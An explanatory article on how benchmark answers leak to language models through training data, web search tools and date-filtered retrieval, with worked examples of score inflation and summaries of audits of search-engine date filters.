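# Web Search and Retrieval Access as a Breach of Freshness in AI Evaluation

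## Fresh questions, training cutoffs and search tools

Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with benchmarks, which are sets of questions whose answers the tester already has. A benchmark score measures how well a model solves a given kind of problem only if the model has not been exposed to the answers beforehand. This is hard to ensure because developers train these models on vast amounts of text, much of it copied from the public web, where many benchmarks are also published.

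One common remedy is to ask *fresh questions*, whose answers became public only after the tested model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised them. This works for a model that answers from its training alone. But many models now come with a search tool, which returns what is online on the day of the test, including answers posted after training ended.

### How test answers get into training data

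A benchmark answer leaks most directly when a web page prints it with the question. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, notes that this can happen with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The team searched an index of training text for the raw MMLU questions and used the number of matches as a rough gauge of leakage.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) demonstrates the result with ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model (one without the later tuning that makes a chatbot). The prompt contained five solved examples and one algebra question from MMLU. The model answered the question, then wrote out the next questions of the test in order, with options and correct answers, none of which was in the prompt. Although a capable model might work out an answer, it has no way to deduce the wording of the next question.

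Other benchmarks draw on material that AI developers want for training anyway. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real bugs from open-source software projects, and many AI developers train on open-source code. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks.

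Deleting the test questions from the training text is not enough to prevent leakage. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussion threads can remain and point to the answer. Answers to questions about events can leak even when the training text contains no trace of the question. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the example of a question on whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the training text runs past that date, ordinary news coverage already contains the outcome, and the model can "predict" it from that coverage.

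### Questions newer than the model

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the remedy to programming in *LiveCodeBench*. They collected 511 problems from contests on three competition sites between May 2023 and May 2024, labeled each with its contest date, and compared models on problems from after their *training cutoffs*, the dates after which their training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o did markedly worse on problems from after October 2023, about when its training data supposedly stopped, than on earlier ones. Models from two other developers showed similar drops at other dates.

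The models had probably memorised some of the older problems, though a drop of this kind is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on forecasting questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' documented cutoffs, and four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. They attribute this to models legitimately having more relevant information about events close to their cutoffs. Contest problems depend far less on current affairs than forecasts do, so this explanation applies less to LiveCodeBench. The new problems could also be harder.

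Evaluators have also used fresh questions in other fields. *FutureBench* (2026) includes 1,802 items about news events between November 2024 and April 2026. In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) built 25 data-analysis tasks from biomedical papers that first appeared between July and September 2026. For software, the case for using new bugs rests on results like one in the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Given only the text of a bug report, models named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on other projects.

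The purest fresh questions are about events whose outcomes nobody can yet know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal procedure as asking about unresolved events, waiting, and scoring the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Waiting can take months or years, so researchers who want results sooner run a *backtest*, in which the forecaster must answer questions about already resolved events as if from an earlier date.

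Fresh questions stop being fresh as models' training cutoffs move later. *USA* (2026) describes the sixth release of LiveCodeBench as holding 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. Several current models have stated cutoffs in mid-2026, so all of these problems predate them. *Beyond Passing Tests* points out that a test restricted to problems newer than such a cutoff can draw on only a few months of material.

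A model can also answer a fresh question correctly through informed guesswork. While filtering papers for their biomedical test, Li, Karim and Gensbigler gave GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, only the research question from each of 2,131 papers newer than its training cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but its answers matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of the findings that showed an effect. A run without tools or documents is therefore a useful baseline.

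### How far to trust a stated cutoff

All of this depends on knowing when training ended, and the date a developer publishes is approximate. Developers publish it, as Paleka and colleagues note, to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable. They don't mean it as a guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI gave its cutoff as October 2023, and the model's answers normally fitted that date. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When the researchers added an instruction saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting had become official only on 8 November, but the researchers say in a footnote that they cannot confirm a leak, because in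 October the press was already discussing a November visit and the model could have guessed the most likely day.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimates when a model's financial knowledge runs out. It has 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that became public in that month. Models answered each question three times without tools. The researchers plotted accuracy by month and fitted a line with a high stretch, a downward slope and a low stretch. They took the first month of the low stretch as their estimate of the cutoff, and redrew the question sample 1,000 times to see how far that estimate moved.

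| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Middle 90% of redrawn estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

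The measured cutoffs of the two OpenAI models were later than their stated training cutoffs, by two months for Astra and one to four months for Sol. The other three models' measured cutoffs matched their stated ones. The test used only finance questions, and a model that scores low on questions from later months may still contain individual facts from them.

The word "cutoff" has several meanings, which is part of the difficulty. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data, which leaves five months of thin coverage. Stages of training can also have different cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose main training data runs to September 2025 and later tuning data to May 2026. The same review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot in the sources it examined.

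A model's knowledge can also stop before its declared cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. The quality of GPT-OSS-120B's answers dropped in September 2023, well before the mid-2024 cutoff OpenAI declared. Claude Sonnet 4 declined in two steps, in early 2023 and December 2024. Asking a model for its cutoff does not help, since Grok 4 gave a date a full year earlier than the one its developer declared. When choosing fresh questions, the risk comes from training data that extends past the declared cutoff, not from knowledge that stops early.

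A careful tester therefore leaves a margin after the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest a few months, or else using the model's release date, since the weights (the numbers that training sets) normally stay fixed after release. However, margins are getting tight. The biomedical test by Li, Karim and Gensbigler starts in July 2026, just after the latest cutoff stated by the developers of the eight models it tests. For one of those models, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discloses that it collected some of the training data no later than 6 August 2026, so some of the July papers could fall inside that period. Astra scored 50.7% without tools, not far above the 46.7% of Claude Opus 5.5, so there is no obvious sign that it had seen the papers, but with 25 tasks it would be hard to tell. Li, Karim and Gensbigler warn that published cutoffs do not prove that a model has not already seen the material.

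### What a search agent does

A language model on its own produces only text. To make a search agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that carries out certain requests. The program gives the model the question and a description of the available tools. The model writes a search query, and the program sends it to a search engine and pastes the results into the model's context window, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next words. The results are usually a list of page titles and addresses, each with a snippet of a line or two from the page.

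The model can now write another query or request one of the pages. If it requests a page, the program fetches the text and adds it to the context as well. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent often splits a complicated question into parts and handles them one at a time.

In this loop, the answer can reach the model in a search snippet before it opens any page. The loop also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so even an accurate training cutoff doesn't limit what enters the context. Zhang and Stadie state that their assumption that later outcomes cannot leak depends on the model being frozen and having no retrieval tools. Han and colleagues named one version of the problem *search-time contamination*, in which the search returns material derived from the test set itself.

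In an older arrangement, the tester supplies the documents instead of letting the model search for them. *FutureBench* chose the passages and reused the same questions and passages to compare prompts. The tester can then read every passage beforehand and check what it reveals about the answer. With live search, the tester chooses only the question. The search engine picks the pages, their owners can edit them at any time, and a run a week later may return different results.

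A *closed-book* test allows no search, browsing or supplied documents, while an *open-web* test allows live search and browsing during the run. Other tests allow limited access. Li, Karim and Gensbigler switched off general web search and gave their agents literature tools designed to return only records dated before a cutoff. They also ran every task closed-book. Models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks closed-book, and access to data and tools added 32 to 55 percentage points. Even with the search restrictions, the researchers do not claim that the agents derived every correct answer independently.

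### The Brier score

Most of these tests count right answers. Forecasts need a different measure, because a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance is neither right nor wrong when it rains. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *P* and the outcome *Y*, where *Y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*P* − *Y*)²

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. The score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the bank cuts and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. On average, forecasters get their best score by stating the probability they believe.

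Because the score squares the error, even a small hint can improve it substantially. Suppose the bank does cut, and some later text the model picked up before answering had moved its forecast from 60% to 80%. This shift, halfway to certainty, lowers the score from 0.16 to 0.04, removing three quarters of the error. Zhang and Stadie derive this result for hints absorbed in training, and the same arithmetic applies to hints from search results, so a page can distort a forecasting score even if it doesn't contain the outcome.

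### A contest problem, one evening late

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) discusses a real contest problem that can serve as the basis for an invented case. The contestant gets two strings of zeros and ones, the longer of them up to a million digits, and must find the smallest number of digits to flip in the shorter string so that it appears somewhere inside the longer one. Trying every position can take hundreds of billions of comparisons, far too many for the three-second limit. A contestant who is told to recast the counting of mismatches as a convolution, an operation that a standard algorithm called the fast Fourier transform performs quickly, has most of the solution.

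Suppose a contest first sets this problem on a Sunday in September, and the model under test has a June training cutoff. The organisers post the editorial, their official explanation of the solution, on Tuesday evening. The tester runs the model on Wednesday morning.

In the closed-book run, the model has to find the trick on its own or fail. In the open-web run, the agent searches for the problem's title and finds the editorial near the top of the results, with a snippet that mentions the Fourier transform. The agent then writes a correct program, and the tester records that it solved a problem from three months after the training cutoff.

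Saving the problem early would not have prevented this. Zheng and colleagues collect their problems during live contests, before any accepted solutions, editorials or discussion threads appear. This keeps solutions and discussion out of the stored copy but does not affect what the organisers publish two days later. If the tester had run the same agent on Tuesday afternoon, the agent would have had to work out the convolution itself.

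## When the answer to a fresh question becomes reachable

In the convolution example, the open-web test was sound on Tuesday afternoon and spoiled by Wednesday morning, with the same model and the same problem. The organisers had posted the editorial in between. Whether a test is sound depends on the order of three dates:

- *C*, the end of the model's training data
- *A*, the *answer date*, when the answer, or material that gives it away, first became public
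- *R*, the date of the latest material that the model's tools can return

A question is clean only if *A* is later than both *C* and *R*. The model may have memorised an answer that came out before *C*, and it may look up one that came out before *R*.

A closed-book test has no *R*, so only the training cutoff matters. On the open web, *R* is the time of the run, so later runs have a later *R*. A question that is fresh for a given model will therefore always be fresh for that model, but under open search it stays clean only until somebody publishes the answer.

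When the tester restricts the search to older pages, *R* depends on what the filter lets through rather than on the cutoff date. *FORECASTGYM* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a game preview that a website later rewrites into a report of the result. The page keeps its early date, so it passes the filter even though it now contains the score. If the tester instead saved the search results while the question was still open, *R* stays at the date of saving.

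A model can also get later information without searching, from the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. Paleka and colleagues mention that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's knowledge ended in November 2024. A tester therefore has to treat the system prompt as a tool and check how recent its information is.

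*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition for forecasting tests. The training cutoff must be no later than the *information cutoff*, the latest date from which the forecaster is supposed to see any material, and the information cutoff must come before the event resolves. The first requirement matters when comparing models, because a model whose training ran two weeks past the information cutoff may not know the outcome, but it was trained on two weeks of news that its competitors cannot see. *OracleProto* excludes such questions for that model instead of marking them wrong.

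The answer date can be harder to determine than the other two. A betting site may settle a question hours after the match has ended, when the result is already widely available online. Tao and colleagues stop collecting evidence at the question's deadline, the start of the event or the settlement, whichever comes first.

### One contest under four set-ups

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests. *Codeforces Round 1085 (Div. 1 + Div. 2) Editorial*, by the contest author awang11 (2026), explains the solutions to one of these contests, with up to three hints before each solution. The revision that added the hints is timestamped 01:10 on 9 March 2026. Suppose the contest ran from 17:00 to 20:00 on 8 March, and the model under test has training data up to December 2025.

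| Set-up | Latest material from the tools (*R*) | Clean by the dates? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, on any day | None | Yes |
| Open web on 10 March | 10 March | No |
| Search limited to before the contest | 7 March | Yes, if the limit holds |
| Open web at 18:00 on 8 March | 18:00 on 8 March | Yes |

The closed-book result depends entirely on the training cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured knowledge ran past its stated February cutoff, so even a closed-book run of that model on a March contest would be doubtful.

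In the second set-up, the agent doesn't need to be lucky. awang11 later added a link to the editorial in the announcement of a round by the same two authors, so an agent that finds the announcement is one click from the solutions. Editorials usually appear soon after a round. A reply to an old forum post by nkamzabek refers to an internal Codeforces policy of publishing them within 24 hours. Contestants also write up their own solutions. *Nebius Round 2 (Codeforces Round 1088, Div. 1 + Div. 2)* (orz, 2026) does this for five problems from a later contest. A tester who watches only for the official editorial may therefore put the answer date too late, so the safe assumption is that answers are available from the end of the contest.

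A delay that is harmless in a closed-book test can thus invalidate an open-web one. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on new mathematics competitions between a few hours and a few days after they end. They argue that developers need much longer than that to work new problems into a model's training, which is a good defence of their closed-book results. But an agent with open search could read the solutions on the evening the competition ends.

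Some contest problems are not new on the day of the contest, so their answers can be reachable even when the search is limited to earlier pages. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a search agent, to look for earlier versions of 2025 competition problems. It found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, and of 1 of the 30 from HMMT, a university-run tournament. For those problems the answer date may be years before the contest, and neither fresh questions nor a perfect date limit would help. They report that these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results.

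A run during the contest needs no filter to avoid the editorial, but nobody can repeat the run later. A model released in April has missed the three hours when open search could not return the editorial, so its developers can compare it with the March models only by using one of the other set-ups.

### How much a leak adds to a score

A tester can tell from the dates whether an answer was reachable. The effect on the score also depends on how often the system retrieved the answer and how much it helped.

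Let *s* be the share of questions for which the system retrieved the answer. On those questions its accuracy is *a* with the leak, and would have been *a*₀ without it. On all other questions its accuracy is *b*. Then:

reported score = (1 − *s*) × *b* + *s* × *a*

score without the leak = (1 − *s*) × *b* + *s* × *a*₀

inflation = *s* × (*a* − *a*₀)

The inflation equals the share of questions with a retrieved answer multiplied by the accuracy gain on those questions. Accuracy on the other questions, *b*, cancels out.

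For example, suppose an agent takes a test of 2,500 questions and retrieves the answers to 84 of them, or 3.36%, a rate that Han and colleagues measured on one benchmark. If retrieval raises its accuracy on those 84 questions by 20 percentage points, its overall score is inflated by 0.0336 × 20 = 0.67 points, or about 17 questions. The inflation would reach its maximum of 3.36 points if the agent got all 84 right with retrieval and would have got all of them wrong without it.

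A high rate of leakage can also have little effect if the model can already answer most of the questions without search. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For 60 of them, the agent visited a page with both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. The score had so little room to improve that it is almost no evidence of whether the agent copied.

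The same formula works for Brier scores, except that lower is better and the leak shows up as a reduction. Take an invented backtest in which search reveals 41% of the outcomes, the share of questions for which El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found the answer through Google. On those questions the forecaster gives 90% to what actually happened and scores 0.01. On the rest it scores 0.24, hardly better than always saying 50%. Overall:

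0.41 × 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.24 ≈ 0.146

If the forecaster would also have scored 0.24 on the revealed questions without the leak, the leak has taken 0.094 off its score. A forecaster would score 0.24 by assigning a probability of 51% to the correct outcome every time, and 0.146 by assigning about 62%, so the leak makes a forecaster with almost no skill look moderately good.

The 0.01 probably overstates how much a leak helps. El Lahib and colleagues gave a model different sets of pages for the same 93 questions. It scored 0.242 on average with only leak-free pages and 0.108 with only pages that stated or strongly hinted at the answer. Replacing 0.01 with 0.108 in the example gives an overall score of 0.186 and reduces the distortion to 0.054. The median score with the leaking pages was 0.014, close to the invented figure, so a minority of forecasts that went badly wrong despite the leak must have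 raised the average. An agent doing its own search would also see many leak-free pages alongside the leaking ones, which could weaken the effect further.

### Why the other questions are the wrong comparison

The original run does not measure *a*₀. Using *b* in its place, and so comparing the questions whose answers leaked with those whose answers did not, works only if the two groups are equally hard. There are good reasons to expect that they are not. Widely copied questions may be old and easy, but an agent probably searches longer when it is stuck, which gives it more chances to find a copy of a hard question.

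Han and colleagues encountered this problem with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Accuracy on the contaminated questions was no higher than on the others, but when they blocked Hugging Face and asked the contaminated questions again, the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, fell. The first comparison did not show the effect of the leak because the agent would have done worse on the contaminated questions without the copies.

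Asking the same questions again with the source blocked therefore gives the better estimate of *a*₀, though still an imperfect one. The measured gain will be too small if the agent finds the answer on another site, and too large if blocking a whole site also removes pages the agent was using legitimately.

A similar mistake can occur with leaks through training. Zhang and Stadie compared a Qwen model's forecasts on questions that resolved before and after July 2025, and the raw gap looked like leakage. They then subtracted GPT-5's gap on the same questions, having chosen GPT-5 because it performed similarly on clean questions, and found no significant sign of leakage. Leakage is still possible, because the Qwen model's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so its training data could have covered both groups of questions.

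### Partial leaks

In practice, much of what an agent finds only partly leaks the answer, such as an editorial's first hint without the solution. The discussion so far has treated an answer as either leaked or not.

Wang and colleagues divide leaks in medical benchmarks into three grades. In the mildest, a web address in the search results contains the benchmark's name or belongs to a site known for hosting test questions. In the second, the agent opens a page that has the question's wording or its specific context, such as the article the question was based on, but not the answer. In the most severe, the page has both the question and the answer.

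They also checked the agent's provisional answer just before and just after each leak. The table gives the percentage of these answers that were correct for three of the six question sets.

| What the agent found | MedQA | MMLU (medical) | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of a benchmark or exam site | 48% → 31% | 53% → 37% | 28% → 17% |
| Question or source passage, no answer | 5% → 23% | 19% → 48% | 14% → 26% |
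| Question and answer | 8% → 90% | 18% → 82% | 19% → 79% |

Wang and colleagues count a step without a provisional answer as wrong, so the percentages are lower than the agent's final accuracy. Some of the changes may only reflect whether the agent had committed to an answer yet. The full answer still had by far the largest effect, though not always immediately. Some websites list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, which at first misled the agent, and it sometimes needed another step or two to correct itself.

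The effect of the source passages is harder to judge. In the table they seem to help, but on MedMCQA, questions with a source passage and no answer had a final accuracy of 62%, against 90% for questions with no leak. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups are similarly difficult and conclude that a passage does not consistently improve performance. But if agents tend to find source passages while struggling with hard questions, the passages could have helped even though final accuracy was low. The before-and-after figures avoid that problem, but they cannot separate the effect of the passage from the progress the agent would have made in one more step anyway. Determining whether the passages help would require running the same questions again without them.

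For forecasting questions, El Lahib and colleagues grade each page from 0 to 4. A page scores 0 if it has no relevant information from after the cutoff, 1 if it has post-cutoff information that is on topic but uninformative, 2 if it gives a weak hint in one direction, 3 if it gives evidence that allows a strong inference, and 4 if it states the answer directly.

A page can leak an answer through what it omits. One of El Lahib and colleagues' questions, with a cutoff in October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The date-restricted search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war. No sentence on the page answers the question, but a reader can safely conclude that the answer is no. El Lahib and colleagues never grade such a page above 3, because a gap in a source may have other explanations. Such leaks are difficult to catch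 because the page contains no statement of the outcome for a program to detect.

To include partial leaks, a tester multiplies the share of questions affected by the score gain for each grade of leak, then adds the results. Suppose an agent finds the full answer to 3% of the questions, which raises its score on them by 60 points, and a useful passage for another 10%, which raises its score on those by 10 points. The overall score is inflated by 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 points, and a check that looks only for full answers misses more than a third of that.

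### Leaks that remain when search is closed

A model with no search tool and a genuinely early training cutoff can still sometimes work out the answer to a backtest question from the fact that somebody is asking it. Paleka and colleagues call this *logical leakage*. In their analogy, a visitor from 2035 asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can already know the answer only if humanity has found alien life by 2035.

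Their more down-to-earth example is a question someone could have asked in 2021: will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100? She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows it is being backtested in 2025 on questions that have all resolved can rule out yes without knowing anything about her health.

This happens in real datasets. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of forecasting questions that had all resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the set had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

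Their remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible outcome could have been checked by the time of the test. The question about the Queen failed this rule in 2025 but passes now, because her hundredth birthday would have been in April 2026, so either answer would be known by now.

The rule does not help with questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues quote one such question, which asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that unless a body had been found there. The dataset containing this question also includes altered versions of questions with the opposite answer, added to balance it, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no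 questions correctly.

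## Audits of date-restricted web search

In the Codeforces example, a search limited to pages from before the contest was clean only if the limit worked. Testers usually set such a limit with a *date filter*, a search-engine setting meant to return only pages from before a chosen date. On Google, for instance, the user adds "before:" and a date to the query. Several teams have checked what these filters return, and all found material from after the cutoff, though their estimates of how much differ widely.

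### Why backtests rely on date filters

Removing search can weaken a forecaster so much that its test results are a poor guide to the system people would actually use. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a test of the forecasting system of that name on prediction markets. The system made its forecasts while the markets were still open, so no outcome could leak. On the 64 markets that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Recent news probably matters more for markets this close to closing than for most questions.

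A backtest needs search that stops at a past date. A date filter provides this for any date and at no cost, without anyone having saved pages in advance. El Lahib and colleagues list several published forecasting systems that depend on filters or on pages' stated publication dates, and they find the same practice in research on fact-checking and news timelines. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives a practical reason for using the date filter of the search engine Brave. Without it, the system would have to fetch many more results and discard most of them as too recent.

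A date filter can return pages that contain information added after the cutoff. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* that a search engine assigns each web address a single estimated date, based on clues such as when it first indexed the page and what dates appear in the text. The filter compares that date with the cutoff, but the reader gets the page as it is now.

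### Searches that returned later events

In one example of how date restrictions can fail, Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result with a claimed publication date of 14 January 2024 highlighted the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

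The top result of a search for "jan 6", restricted to before 2020, was a wrongly dated page containing later information. The next result was an article on the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the US president. Paleka and colleagues argue that this article matched the query only because of 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the Capitol during the count of the electoral votes. Likewise, a search for "wuhan" before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

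Because Paleka and colleagues picked these searches by hand, they show that date filters can fail but not how often.

### An audit of 73,000 pages

To measure how often this happens, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, and set the cutoff for each to the day it opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, which the researchers ran through Google and DuckDuckGo with the date filters on. They fetched about 100 different pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions.

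OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B then graded each page for leakage on the scale from 0 to 4 described earlier, given the question, the cutoff and the true answer. Some information from after the cutoff appeared in 33.2% of the 38,879 pages from Google and 34.5% of the 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one page reached each grade.

| Worst leak found for the question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
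|---|---|---|
| On topic, at least (grade 1 or higher) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Weak hint, at least (grade 2 or higher) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major leak, at least (grade 3 or higher) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Direct answer (grade 4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the number of pages fetched. For 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a direct answer, El Lahib and colleagues found that an average of only 2.6 pages per question gave it. An agent that opened ten of the hundred pages at random would find the answer for about a quarter of those questions. The real risk is probably higher, because agents don't choose pages at random and a page that reports the outcome is likely to look like one of the most relevant results.

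To check the judge, two people graded 134 pages between them and reviewed each other's grades. The judge gave the same grade in 76.1% of cases, counting grades 0 and 1 as one because neither would help a forecaster. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The judge's quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Its F1 score for direct answers, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.82.

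That is good agreement, but small grading errors can have a large effect on the question-level figures. The human sample included at least 19 pages of every grade, whereas direct answers are rare among the pages as a whole. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one harmless page in 500, about 18% of the questions without any answer page would be counted as having one. A sample of 134 pages could easily miss an error rate that low, so the 41% and 55% figures may be too high. They could also be too low, because the judge saw only selected passages of the longest pages and could have missed leaks elsewhere in them.

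Pages generally leaked more often when the cutoff was older. On Google, 46.3% of pages for questions with a 2021 cutoff contained later information, compared with 46.5% for 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025 (there were no questions from 2024). On DuckDuckGo, the share fell from 47.1% to 27.7% over the same years. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the drop to older pages having had more time to be updated, but the questions also differed from year to year, which could account for some of it. Backtests of current models use recent questions, so they probably suffer less than the averages suggest, though leakage is still high at more than a quarter of pages.

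### How later information gets past the filter

El Lahib and colleagues found four main ways that later information gets past a date filter, and the simplest is that someone updates the page after it is published. One of their questions, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023.

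Some pages update automatically, such as Yahoo Finance's price history for Apple shares, an example given by Chai and colleagues. It has an old date and a fixed address but lists daily prices up to whatever day the reader asks for, so a search snippet from it can contain the exact price a forecaster is supposed to predict. *AIA Forecaster* reports a similar case, in which a search tool was asked about shares in the fashion company Tapestry with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The tool returned a price from 23 July 2025, which it had read from a live widget on a finance site.

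Even figures listed under the right date can be later revisions. Paleka and colleagues mention that the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A backtest set in 2000 that uses such a database gives the forecaster earnings figures that nobody outside the company could have seen at the time.

Leaks can also come from the material around an article. For the same North Korea question, the search returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing from after the cutoff. However, a box of related articles next to it included a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023, which revealed the answer.

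Checking the dates printed on pages can fail to catch such leaks, because those dates can be wrong. El Lahib and colleagues asked whether another country would join NATO before 2024, with a search cutoff in November 2021. One page was marked as last updated in 2020, although its text mentioned Finland joining in 2023 and other facts from 2024. The date filter missed this page, and a check of the printed date would have missed it too.

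The last way a page can leak the answer is by not mentioning an event, as in the CNN timeline of the US-Iran conflict that listed no war. Google returned that page for a search restricted to before October 2021, even though its web address contains "2025/06". A simple check of addresses would have caught this page, but it would not catch a similar omission on a page with an old address.

### What the leaks did to forecasts

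El Lahib and colleagues obtained the Brier scores of 0.242 and 0.108 quoted earlier by testing GPT-OSS-120B on the 93 questions from 2025, all yes-or-no. The model forecast each question with no pages, with pages free of later information, and with pages of different leakage grades.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
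| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The median probability the model gave to the true outcome rose from about 70% with no pages to about 88% with strong leaks. When the model had pages that stated the answer, its forecasts were slightly worse on average without the grade 3 pages. El Lahib and colleagues think the additional pages provide context and keep the model from overreacting to a snippet it has misread. With 93 questions, the difference could also be due to chance.

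The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 probably overstates the effect of leaks on a typical backtest, because an ordinary agent would also read leak-free pages and because El Lahib and colleagues chose these questions for having at least one page that gave away the answer. For many other questions, an agent would find no such page.

Another problem is that the same model graded the pages and made the forecasts. As El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge, it may misread a page the same way in both roles. The judge also knew the true answer. If it sometimes mistook a genuine pre-cutoff article for a leak, it was more likely to do so when the article pointed to the right outcome. Supplying that article would then improve the forecast even though nothing had leaked. Such errors seem unlikely to explain most of so large an effect, but they could explain some of it.

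### A much lower estimate

*AIA Forecaster* reaches a far milder conclusion about its own system. A language model flagged 236 of 4,411 search responses as containing knowledge from after the cutoff. In a manual check of 502 responses, only 16 of the 81 flagged ones were real leaks, and the model had missed 9 others. After correcting for both kinds of error, the paper estimates that about 1.65% of responses contained leaks.

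The effect on the score was tiny. Removing everything the model had flagged changed the system's Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags gave 0.1166. Neither check covers leaks that the model failed to flag, which, judging by the hand-checked sample, were about a third of all leaks.

The two studies' headline figures conflict less than they appear to, because one counts search responses and the other counts questions, each with about 100 pages. If 2.6 answer pages per question is typical of all the questions whose answers leaked on Google, only about 1% of the pages El Lahib and colleagues fetched there gave the answer directly. The *AIA Forecaster* team also excluded a list of pages that often leaked, including weather records, share prices and Wikipedia articles on chess players, which may have lowered its figure.

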